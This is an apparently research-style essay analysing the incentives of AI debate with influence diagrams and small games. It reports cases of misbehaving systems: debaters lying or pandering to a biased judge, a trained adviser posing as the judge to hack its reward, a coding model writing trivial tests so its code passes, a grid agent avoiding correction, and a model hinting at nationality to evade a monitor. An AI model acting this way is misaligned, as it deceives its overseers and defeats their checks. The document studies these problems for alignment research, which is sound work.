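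The main application is an election between two candidates who care only about winning and who each know something about which policy is best. In equilibrium, the voter does no better than by making the best use of one candidate's information. By analogy, a judge would learn no more from two competing experts than from one honest expert, unless the judge can check what they say.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply similar reasoning to AI debate, which they treat as cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. They show that, for any judge, the debaters have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which their messages give the judge no new information about the right answer. Competition alone therefore can't guarantee that a judge will do better with a debate than without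 one.

This is a worst-case result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judges in some experiments learned from competitive debates, and suggest that those debaters had reached a more informative equilibrium. The judges may also have been able to partly check what the debaters told them, which would change the graph.

### A judge with some access to the facts

A judge may be able to test a statement against the facts, which adds an arrow from $T$ to $J$. Or the judge may see evidence, $E$, that depends on the truth, which adds the path $T \to E \to J$. In either case the truth can affect who wins even after both debaters have spoken.

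| Who argues | What the judge has | Can the truth be worth knowing? | Can it affect who wins once the statements are fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lone adviser | Only the statement | No | No |
| Two debaters | Only the statements | Yes, as a clue to the opponent's statement | No |
| Two debaters | The statements and some access to the facts | Yes | Yes |

Such access makes a similar difference in economists' models of elections. Kartik and colleagues describe an earlier model by Heidhues and Lagerlöf in which candidates have a reason to pander to what voters already believe. Laslier and Van der Straeten showed that if the voters have sufficiently precise information of their own, the model has new equilibria in which the candidates reveal everything they know.

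A debater's incentive to tell the truth also depends on whether it can see the judge's evidence before it speaks. Suppose the judge has an official table that lists passport processing times as two weeks, but the real figure is now six. A debater that knows only the real figure will expect the table to support six weeks, and may say six. A debater that has seen the table does better to say two. In the graph, knowing the evidence $E$ blocks the path from the truth $T$ through $E$ to the verdict, so knowing $T$ no longer helps the debater win, except through what it reveals about the opponent.

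The debater's statements can still respond to the truth in this case, because the truth usually affects the table, which affects what the debater says. The grade predictor responds to race in the same way, through the school. So debaters that know what the judge will see have a reason to match their statements to the evidence, and those statements will match the truth only when the evidence does. An arrow straight from $T$ to $J$ is a fair simplification unless the debaters can predict the judge's mistakes, in which case the diagram needs a separate node for the source of those mistakes.

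### A game with two answers

A small game shows the effects and limits of an arrow from the truth to the verdict. Each debater names one of two answers. If they agree, a coin toss decides who wins. If they disagree, the debater with the true answer wins with probability $p$, the truth advantage. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. In this game, Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie means that $p$ is above 0.5.

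Each cell gives debater 1's expected payoff, then debater 2's:

| Debater 1 names | Debater 2 names | Any $p$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | True answer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| True answer | False answer | $p$, $1-p$ | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| False answer | True answer | $1-p$, $p$ | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| False answer | False answer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

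At $p = 0.7$, debater 1 gains 0.2 by telling the truth, whatever debater 2 does. Against a truthful opponent it gets 0.5 instead of 0.3, and against a lying one it gets 0.7 instead of 0.5. The same goes for debater 2, so both tell the truth. At $p = 0.4$, each debater gains 0.1 by lying, again whatever the other does, so both lie.

As before, the control incentive on the verdict depends on comparing what debater 1 expects from its best statement with what it would expect if the judge returned the other statement's verdict:

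| $p$ | What both debaters do | Debater 1 expects | With the other statement's verdict | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | Tell the truth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Anything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Lie | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The difference is always $|p - 0.5|$. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, so debater 1 has no control incentive but also no reason to tell the truth. In this game, then, any judge who rewards either honesty or lying gives the debaters an incentive to control the verdict. The graph is the same for all three values of $p$.

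Knowing the truth is useful to liars as well. Suppose the two answers are true equally often and debater 1 has to guess. At $p = 0.7$, against a truthful opponent, it gets 0.5 when it guesses right and 0.3 when it guesses wrong, for an average of 0.4. Knowing the truth would raise that to 0.5, so the truth has a value of information of 0.1. At $p = 0.4$, against a lying opponent, guessing gives an average of 0.45. Knowing the truth would let the debater avoid the true answer and get 0.5, so the value of information is 0.05.

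In both cases debater 1 also has a response incentive on the truth, because its best answer changes when the truth does. But it is truth-tracking, meaning it argues for whichever answer is true, only at $p = 0.7$. So a graph that admits a response incentive can't show that the debaters will be honest.

Hammond and colleagues warn that when several agents interact, information can harm the agent that receives it if the others know it has the information. This can't happen to a debater in a zero-sum debate, because the debater could ignore the information and still secure the same chance of winning.

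At $p = 0.7$ the judge would get 30% of disagreements wrong, but the debaters never disagree and give the right answer every time. In theory, $p = 0.51$ would have the same effect, but lying would lower a debater's expected payoff by only 0.01, and a noisy training process might not pick up such a small difference.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* generalizes the game. For each pair of answers, it calculates what each debater can expect to win if both argue as well as they can. Choosing an answer then becomes a symmetric zero-sum game with those expected winnings as payoffs. The paper calls a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to a true answer. The two-answer game is truth-promoting at $p = 0.7$ but not at $p = 0.5$, where telling the truth is only one equilibrium among many. If there are more than two answers, the truth has to beat every false one, including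 the most persuasive.

### What determines the truth advantage?

The rules of a debate can raise $p$ without making the judge wiser. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) give the example of a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists who care only about winning argue opposite sides. Each must submit four historical examples, which the politician checks, and an economist loses at once if any of their examples does not support their side.

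Suppose 32 of 40 past rises support one side and eight support the other, and the politician doesn't know which side has more. Either economist can find four examples, so the politician learns nothing when both do. But the politician can announce a random ranking of possible submissions in advance and promise to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with more examples has more possible submissions to choose from, so is more likely to have the higher-ranked one.

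If each economist submitted a single example, the side with 32 would hold the top-ranked one 80% of the time. With four examples each, that side has 35,960 possible submissions and the other side has 70, so it wins about 99.8% of the time. The politician needs to check only eight examples in total and doesn't have to understand any economics. Here each economist has a fixed side, but debaters who could choose would both pick the side with more examples. The method assumes that the judge wants the better-supported side to win.

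*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives debaters an incentive to be honest by having the judge check a small part of the argument. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of them. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted as support, and has at least a one in four chance of picking one she misdescribed. The judge has to assess only that paper. After ten independent attempts, Bob's chance of catching her is at least about 94%.

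If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues prove that, under these rules, Alice can always win by being honest if her claim is true, and an honest Bob wins with overwhelming probability if it is false, whatever the other debater does. The proof treats human judgments on the smallest sub-claims as the standard of correctness, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict if the judge gets those wrong.

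On some questions, the debater defending the wrong answer has an advantage even if the judge can check facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models the world as a list of features. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. A debater gains nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and have the judge check it. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal every relevant feature, so the correct answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the correct answer is no longer guaranteed to win.

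The paper gives several examples of how the truth can then lose. If a claim is true only when ten conditions all hold, its defender has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem, which forces its opponent to use a turn on the equally unlikely fix. If the question is whether an odd or even number of features are present, the judge may stay at 50% until a debater reveals the last feature. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal them all, the best answer for both is "50%", even though both know the truth.

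### A judge who leans towards one answer

So far $p$ has been the same whichever answer is true. Suppose instead that the judge finds answer A more natural than answer B. When A is true, the judge sides with the truth in 90% of disagreements, but when B is true, only 40% of the time:

| True answer | Judge sides with A | Judge sides with B | Best answer for both debaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
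| A | 90% | 10% | A |
| B | 60% | 40% | A |

If the two answers are true equally often, this judge's average $p$ is 0.65, but both debaters always say A, so they are wrong on every question where the answer is B. A judge with $p = 0.65$ on every question would get honest answers every time, so a test that measured only the judge's average accuracy would not detect the problem.

This judge responds to the truth, since A wins less often when it is false. But even then A wins more than half of disagreements, so the truth has no value of information for the debaters, although the graph allows it. The debaters track the truth only if A wins more than half of disagreements when it is true and fewer than half when it is false.

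*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong expectations and then updates correctly on the evidence. The percentages in the table fit this model if the judge's chance of siding with A equals their confidence in A, the judge initially thinks A is about 3.7 times as likely as B, and the evidence shifts those odds by a factor of about 2.4 towards the truth. The final odds for A are then 9 to 1 when A is true and 3 to 2 when it is false. With the same evidence but no initial bias, the judge would side with the truth 71% of the time, whether A or B was true. Debate with the biased judge would produce honest answers when B is true only if the evidence shifted the odds by a factor of more than 3.7.

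Language models may already adapt to judges in this way. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models tended to prefer positions that suited the judge's persona over ones that matched their own prior beliefs. Because the questions had no established right answer, this is evidence that the models responded to the judge's views, but it doesn't show that they lied about facts.

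Competition can also lead to exaggeration instead of pandering. In an election where candidates can choose from a continuous range of policies, Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both candidates exaggerate what they know. If the candidates proposed what they each thought best, a rational voter would learn from both proposals, and so would give the initial expectation less weight than either candidate did. The voter would then prefer the more extreme candidate, which gives both a reason to exaggerate. Whether a debater panders to the judge or exaggerates therefore depends on which answers are available and how the judge reasons.

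### Don't honest advocates also want to win?

A debater can have an incentive to control the verdict and still be honest. An honest lawyer also wants to win the case and chooses every word with the verdict in mind. At $p = 0.7$, this incentive is exactly what makes the debaters tell the truth. *Agent Incentives* also describes a control incentive that it treats as acceptable. Its redesigned post recommender still has an incentive to control the number of clicks that a separate model predicts, so it keeps showing people posts they like.

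But an honest lawyer minds lying even when it helps her win, so a diagram of her decision would have arrows running directly to her utility from both the truth and her statement. In the two-answer game at $p = 0.4$, a lie raises her chance of winning by 0.1. If she minds lying more than she values that increase, she tells the truth and wins less often. A debater whose reward depends only on the verdict lies, because nothing in its reward offsets the increase.

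At $p = 0.7$, however, the lawyer and the debater behave identically, so watching a debater tell the truth to a good judge can't show which of the two it resembles. They differ only on questions where a falsehood would win, which are also where the judge is least likely to notice a lie. Developers could try to give the debater a similar disincentive by penalising its lies, but someone would have to recognise those lies, and people use debate because they often can't.

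Even if the true answer always wins, the debater can choose how to argue for it. Suppose a calm and complete case for the true answer would win 70% of the time, and a frightening but accurate one would win 75%. The incentive to control the verdict favours the frightening case, while an advocate who wanted the judge to understand the issue might choose the calm one. If both cases would win equally often, the incentive favours neither, and the debater has the kind of freedom that Holland and colleagues studied. It could influence the judge's beliefs about other matters by choosing which accurate facts to present and how to frame and order them.

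## Could the incentive be removed, as other AI designs try to do?

Deleting either the arrow from the statements to the verdict or the arrow from the verdict to the reward would remove a debater's control incentive. Other AI designs try something similar by preventing an agent from influencing part of its own evaluation. In the 2019 paper that contains the debate diagram, Everitt and colleagues diagram three such designs: supervised learning, counterfactual oracles, and agents that judge their plans by their current reward function. Each design gives something up by deleting an arrow, and debate would give up more than any of them.

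### Answers fixed in advance

In supervised learning, developers already have the correct answers to the questions they ask, and the system earns reward for matching them. The influence diagram has no arrow from the system's answer to the correct answer. For example, a system that estimates how long passports took to arrive last year can't change the records, so it can earn more reward only by being more accurate. After training, the system keeps answering as if its answers had no effect on the world, even if people act on them.

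Theorem proving has the same structure, because a computer can check a proposed proof. This structure requires a person or program that can tell which answers are right. Debate is for questions where nobody can do this, such as the one about climate policy.

### Counterfactual oracles

Some answers can be checked only later, and by then they may have changed the outcome, as when a published forecast moves a share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way round this. Usually, their oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the true value and scores the oracle's accuracy. If $F$ is the true value, $o$ is the oracle's prediction, and $I_E$ is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, one suitable reward is

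$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore does best by predicting the average value $F$ would have if nobody read the answer.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues draw this as two diagrams, one in which people read the answer and no arrows lead to the reward, and one in which the answer is hidden and no arrow leads from it to the world. The paper with the debate diagram combines these into one diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on the copy in which nobody read the answer.

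Removing the incentive can make predictions wrong for the people who read them, as an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows. They trained an oracle to predict the profits of fictional companies without any incentive to influence them. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle predicts 6, and the company then earns 7.8. An ordinary predictor could correctly predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

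The design also needs an outcome that a machine can eventually measure. An oracle has an incentive to predict correctly whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is hidden. When its answer is hidden, users also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

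### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that acts over many steps may be able to alter the program that rewards it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that is supposed to collect diamonds on a small grid. The program mistakenly rewards rocks instead, until the agent passes a user who corrects the program. The agent can also change the program's settings itself. An ordinary agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

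One solution is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent planning at time $k$ maximises the sum of future rewards $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the settings of the reward function at that time. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead. This deletes the arrow from future settings to the reward, so the agent no longer gains directly by changing them.

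An agent may still gain indirectly from controlling its settings, because its future self will act on whatever settings it has then. If an agent that takes this into account is mistakenly set to collect rocks instead of diamonds, it avoids the user so that nobody corrects the mistake, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its future self will share its current goal has no reason to avoid the user, so it can be corrected and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. But it may work against itself, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them. In both versions, the arrow from the state of the world to the reward remains, so an agent can still exploit a reward function that rewards the wrong things.

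### What would happen if debate lost the arrow?

The diagrams in these papers show what would follow from deleting the arrows in debate, though the papers don't try to do so. Without the arrow from the verdict to the reward, training would have nothing to reinforce. Without the arrow from the statements to the verdict, the judge would decide as if there had been no debate. For example, a judge who is right 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time after a debate would go back to being right 60% of the time.

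A designer could try to avoid this by using two verdicts, much as the counterfactual oracle uses two copies of the world. People would rely on a verdict that takes the debate into account, while the debaters' reward would come from a second evaluation that their statements can't affect. But if the second evaluation comes from a judge who hasn't heard the debate, training rewards debaters for giving the answer that judge already believed. In the vacation example, both debaters would say Bali. If it comes from a judge who has heard the debate, the statements can influence that judge, which restores the deleted path.

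The remaining option is an answer key, whether it exists already or arrives later. This removes the incentive without teaching the debaters to pander, but anyone who has a key can train a system on it directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* about their own experiment, in which they trained debaters on mathematics problems but withheld the answers to imitate questions that have no key. A system they trained with the key for comparison solved, at its best, 77.3% of new problems, compared with 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for a lone adviser. Debate closed a little under half of the gap between the lone adviser and the system trained with the key.

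Developers could also use an answer key to reward a debater for convincing the judge of the right answer. The debater would still have a control incentive on the verdict, but the reward would favour correct verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues tried this with a critic, it learned only slowly. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so they suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Debaters trained this way might stay honest on questions without an answer key, but the reward would not ensure it.

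### A more selective cut

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects that don't pass through a sensitive variable. In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river for a reward of 10, or take the long path for a reward of 1. If it evaluates its plans as though the person will stay put, it gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path.

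This works because a long path to the reward avoids the sensitive variable. In debate, every path to the reward passes through the verdict, so if the verdict is the sensitive variable, the method gives every statement the same reward.

A more detailed diagram might make part of the idea workable. Suppose a statement can affect the verdict both by frightening the judge and by helping them understand the evidence. Designers could try to reward only the second effect by estimating what the judge would have decided if they had stayed calm. To do this, designers would need a good model of the judge and would have to decide in advance which kinds of influence are legitimate.

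Even then, the debater might frighten the judge by accident. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues found that users' preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are also harmless.

### Does it help to freeze the judge?

Reward modelling, which the 2019 paper also diagrams, can leave people's feedback open to influence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from interaction with a user, then training an agent to maximise it. The agent's actions affect what the user sees, and therefore the user's feedback and later rewards. The agent could gain by acting in ways that attract feedback that raises its later rewards. Debate would have the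 same problem if developers kept retraining a model of the judge on people's verdicts. For example, a debater that taught people to trust confident arguments would later face a judge that was easier to persuade.

Freezing the judge model prevents the debaters from changing how it decides. If the verdict is $J = f(\text{statements};\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is the judge's way of deciding, freezing fixes $\Theta$, just as the redesigned agent on the grid holds its reward settings fixed. But the statements still affect $J$, so the debaters keep their control incentive on the verdict and can look for mistakes in how the judge decides. This would be harmless if the judge were a reliable proof checker, because only valid proofs would pass. But a language model makes mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit, and a frozen one never learns from them.

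This happened in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge was a frozen language model weaker than the system it judged. The lone adviser learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60% of the way through. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

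When a critic was added as an opponent and rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, the same frozen judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. But in early trials the critic, too, exploited the judge's preference for length. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem.

Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a stricter limit in their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of safe answers, such as yes and no. Both limits restrict what an agent can say but leave the path to the reward in place.

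Developers could instead retrain the judge whenever they discover a weakness. That would stop debaters from exploiting the same mistake indefinitely, but it would also let their statements influence the judge's future standards. Developers who can't build a flawless judge have to choose between these two risks.

### Relying on the opponent and the judge

Newer designs also leave some incentive to influence the evaluator. *MONA* rewards each action only for its immediate results and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. This removes the incentive to set up future rewards, but it also rules out brilliant strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each action. The paper recommends combining the method with scalable oversight, a family of techniques, including debate, meant to help people supervise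 systems more capable than themselves.

Debate relies on the opponent and the judge's checks to direct this remaining incentive towards the truth. The best argument for relying on them is that the opponent improves along with the debater, whereas a fixed safeguard becomes weaker relative to the system as the system becomes more capable. In self-play, a model that gets better at constructing misleading arguments can also get better at finding their flaws, and it earns reward for pointing them out.

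Some evidence also suggests that rewards can override a system's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told a debater to give wrong answers, and training still made it about as accurate as one with ordinary instructions. This supports debate only modestly, since much the same happened to a lone adviser before it began to exploit the judge. The rewards also overrode good instructions, as critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them.

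The main argument against relying on the opponent is that it earns its reward from the same judge, so it is not an independent safeguard. It corrects a falsehood only if the correction is likely to win, which requires a truth advantage above 0.5. If the judge has a weakness, both debaters have a reason to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

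Human judges have such weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that devices such as jargon and fallacious reasoning moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. An honest debater could use some of the same devices, so they don't necessarily favour lies. But if only the dishonest debater used them, a shift of that size would reduce a truth advantage of 0.55 to about 0.46, making lying the better strategy.

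In mathematics, researchers can see when a judge starts rewarding wrong answers, because they can look up the right ones. Developers could run the same test during any debate training by including some questions with known answers. They couldn't run it on the questions for which they need debate, so they would have to assume that the judge's weaknesses on those questions are no worse than on the test questions.

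## What does the graph leave out about the judge and the debaters?

The 2019 diagram reduces the judge to a single node for the verdict. It includes the debaters' rewards but not the actions that people want the verdict to guide. It also relies on the assumption that each debater pursues the reward drawn in its colour. Extra nodes and arrows can represent the judge's state of mind and the consequences of the verdict, but only experiments can show whether a trained debater pursues its reward.

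### Inside the judge

Everitt and colleagues leave modellers free to merge several variables into one node or to split one node into several, depending on how much detail they need. A single verdict node is enough for comparing debate with other designs, but it hides how a debater wins. Their rules also allow a more detailed version, with the reading, beliefs and feelings of the judge between the statements and the verdict:

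$$S \to W \to \{B, F\} \to J \to R.$$

Here $W$ is what the judge reads, which may be less than the debaters wrote, $B$ is what the judge believes about the disputed facts, and $F$ is how the judge feels. All three lie on a path from a debater's statement to that debater's reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on each.

Suppose that Alice, who is arguing for Alaska, wins half the time if she doesn't mention the passport. Her chance rises by 20 percentage points if the judge believes the passport will be late, and by 15 if the judge is worried. A calm explanation produces only the belief, which gives her a 70% chance. A story about a family stranded at the airport produces both, which gives her an 85% chance, so she tells the story. Her chance would fall to 70% if the judge heard the story but stayed calm, and to 65% if the judge felt the worry but didn't form the belief. Alice therefore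 has a control incentive on both the judge's belief and worry.

None of these numbers depends on whether the passport really will be late, so a false story works just as well if the judge can't check it. We could add a node for whether the judge's belief is accurate, with arrows into it from the belief and from the truth. But no arrow would run from accuracy to the verdict, because a judge acts on a false belief the same way as on a true one. Accuracy would therefore not be on any path to the reward, and any effect on it would be a side effect.

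So a debater has an incentive to make the judge believe whatever wins the debate, true or false, but no control incentive specifically to inform or mislead the judge.

Splitting the judge into parts helps only if the parts are well defined. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and change. Researchers can measure a judge's beliefs by asking for a probability after each statement. It is much harder to change how worried a judge is without changing what they read. Worry may also make a late passport seem more likely, which adds an arrow from $F$ to $B$. In that case, removing the effect of the worry would also change the belief.

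### When the verdict changes the answer

The share-price predictor in the 2019 paper can make its own forecast come true. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless, the company may go bankrupt as a result.

A debate could have the same effect. Suppose a user asks whether a bank will fail this month and publishes the verdict. If the verdict is that the bank will survive, most customers leave their money where it is. If the verdict is that the bank will fail, many of them withdraw it:

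| Published verdict | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the verdict is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank will survive | 20% | 80% |
| The bank will fail | 95% | 95% |

The true answer now depends on the verdict, so it can't be a fixed fact that the debaters know before they speak. An arrow from the verdict back to such a fact would create a loop, which influence diagrams don't allow, so what happens to the bank needs its own node after the verdict.

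If the reward depends only on the verdict, no path leads from the bank's fate to the reward, so the debaters have no control incentive on that fate. If the judge finds both answers equally convincing, a debater gains nothing by predicting failure rather than survival. A debater might still cause a run on the bank, but only as a side effect of winning.

Now suppose that the developers don't trust the judge, so they wait a month and reward the debater whose answer came true. If the debaters disagree and the judge sides with each half the time, the bank fails 57.5% of the time, which is the average of 95% and 20%. The debater that predicted failure therefore wins 57.5% of the time. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the verdict and a coin toss decides who gets the reward, so each wins half the time. Predicting failure is then better whatever the opponent does:

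| | Opponent predicts failure | Opponent predicts survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater predicts failure | 50% | 57.5% |
| Debater predicts survival | 42.5% | 50% |

Both debaters predict failure, the user publishes the prediction, and the bank fails 95% of the time instead of 20%. The developers' records would show that the debaters were nearly always right. Rewarding debaters for real outcomes, which seems like a natural remedy for an unreliable judge, adds an arrow from the bank's outcome to the reward and so gives the debaters an incentive to influence whether the bank fails. Counterfactual oracles avoid this incentive by hiding the answer whenever the outcome determines the reward.

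The judge's preferences can also bring the problem back without any new arrow to the reward. A judge who wants the published verdict to be accurate and foresees the withdrawals would prefer "fail", which is right 95% of the time, to "survive", which is right 80% of the time. Debaters rewarded only for the verdict would then argue for failure because the judge prefers that verdict.

### Does a debater pursue the reward in the diagram?

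Everitt and colleagues treat a system's utility as a useful fiction, so the utility drawn for a debater is correct if it predicts what the debater does. The most important predictions are about questions harder than those in training, and these predictions are also the most likely to fail.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to show why. Its example is a system that learns to say whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers once the code contains flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

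Friedl and colleagues call a system honest if it gives the answer it believes most likely. They prove that training may produce a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept, even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training. The theorem assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions, and that the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers.

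Their model has one system and one evaluator, but the same ambiguity arises in debate, where training with a good judge can't distinguish an honest debater from one that only wants to win. The diagram gives both the goal of winning. It would be good if the diagram were wrong about this, because an honest debater would stay honest even with a judge it could fool. The theorem shows that the worse outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so methods that examine the system's internal workings might avoid the problem.

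In self-play, one network argues both sides. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the network's total reward is 1 in every debate, whoever wins. Training still favours winning arguments, because it reinforces each side's statements according to that side's result. But if a network learned to maximise its total reward across both roles, it would have no incentive to influence the verdict.

### How to test what a system pursues

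Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose a way to find out by experiment which parts of a system are agents and what they pursue. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can run left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by running right and 30% by running left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, it will run left. It will also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

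These changes show that the mouse adapts, but not whether it wants the cheese or just likes being on the right. To find out, the experimenters can make the cheese equally easy to get from either side and then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

For a debater, the judge plays the part of the ice and the reward plays the part of the cheese. Researchers could make the following changes, retraining the debater after each one:

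| Change | Expected result if the debater pursues its reward | What another result might suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a judge who checks sources with one who prefers confidence | It becomes more confident and cites less evidence | Its style is a habit |
| Reward the debater that loses the verdict | It argues badly on purpose | It values winning for its own sake |
| Decide the reward by coin toss, then change the judge | It ignores the change | It values the judge's approval |

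In self-play, each change would also alter the opponent, so researchers would need to train one copy of the debater against a frozen copy to see what the debater was responding to. If a debater failed to adapt, they would also have to check that it had trained for long enough, because the method assumes agents find their best policy after every change.

Retraining tests the training process as well as the model. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, but once the policy is frozen, it generally won't adapt to new effects of its actions.

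Language models can sometimes adapt to a new situation without retraining if someone describes it to them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* partly tests this. Its models tended to side with the judge's persona, and when the judge had no persona, they very rarely argued against their prior beliefs. The researchers hadn't trained the models to win debates, and they describe their own measure of the models' beliefs as relatively weak. The result therefore shows that a description of the judge can change which side a model takes, but not that a debate reward taught it to do so.

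The same test applies to the judge, whom the 2019 diagram treats as part of the environment. If a judge demands stronger evidence after learning that a verdict of "fail" would cause a run on the bank, the judge is adapting to the verdict's effects. The verdict should then be a decision node, and the judge needs a utility. The verdict of a frozen judge model with no information about the withdrawals can remain a chance node.

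Kenton, Kumar and colleagues also found a weakness in earlier uses of incentive diagrams. The redesigned post recommender in *Agent Incentives* earns reward for predicted clicks, and it is supposed to have no incentive to change users' opinions. But if developers build the click-prediction model from past data on users who saw the recommendations, the predictions depend on how posts change people's opinions, and so does the recommender's policy. The original graph has no path that shows this dependence. They conclude that graphical analysis is reliable only if the rules behind the chance and utility nodes don't depend on other rules in the system. A debate can meet this condition if its judge is fixed, but not if the judge learns from people's verdicts on earlier debates.

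A diagram can also mislead if it treats only part of a system as an agent. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will earn, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's goal is accurate prediction, so if the diagram shows only the critic as an agent, the critic seems to have no incentive to influence the world, although the actor and critic together do. Showing only a debater's critic as an agent would likewise hide the debater's incentive to control the verdict.

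### Do incentive diagrams predict what trained models do?

The most direct evidence comes from *MONA*. Researchers at Google DeepMind used influence diagrams to predict a behaviour, then trained language models with and without the incentive for it. In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model an incentive to write easy tests. The researchers' alternative rewards each step separately, which removes that incentive.

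They ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and earned high rewards for programs that did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With the alternative, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both versions tried writing trivial tests during training, but only the one with an incentive to write them learned to do so.

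An accident in another of their experiments shows how a diagram can fail. The model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality openly, but it still hid the information. They think it did so because it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

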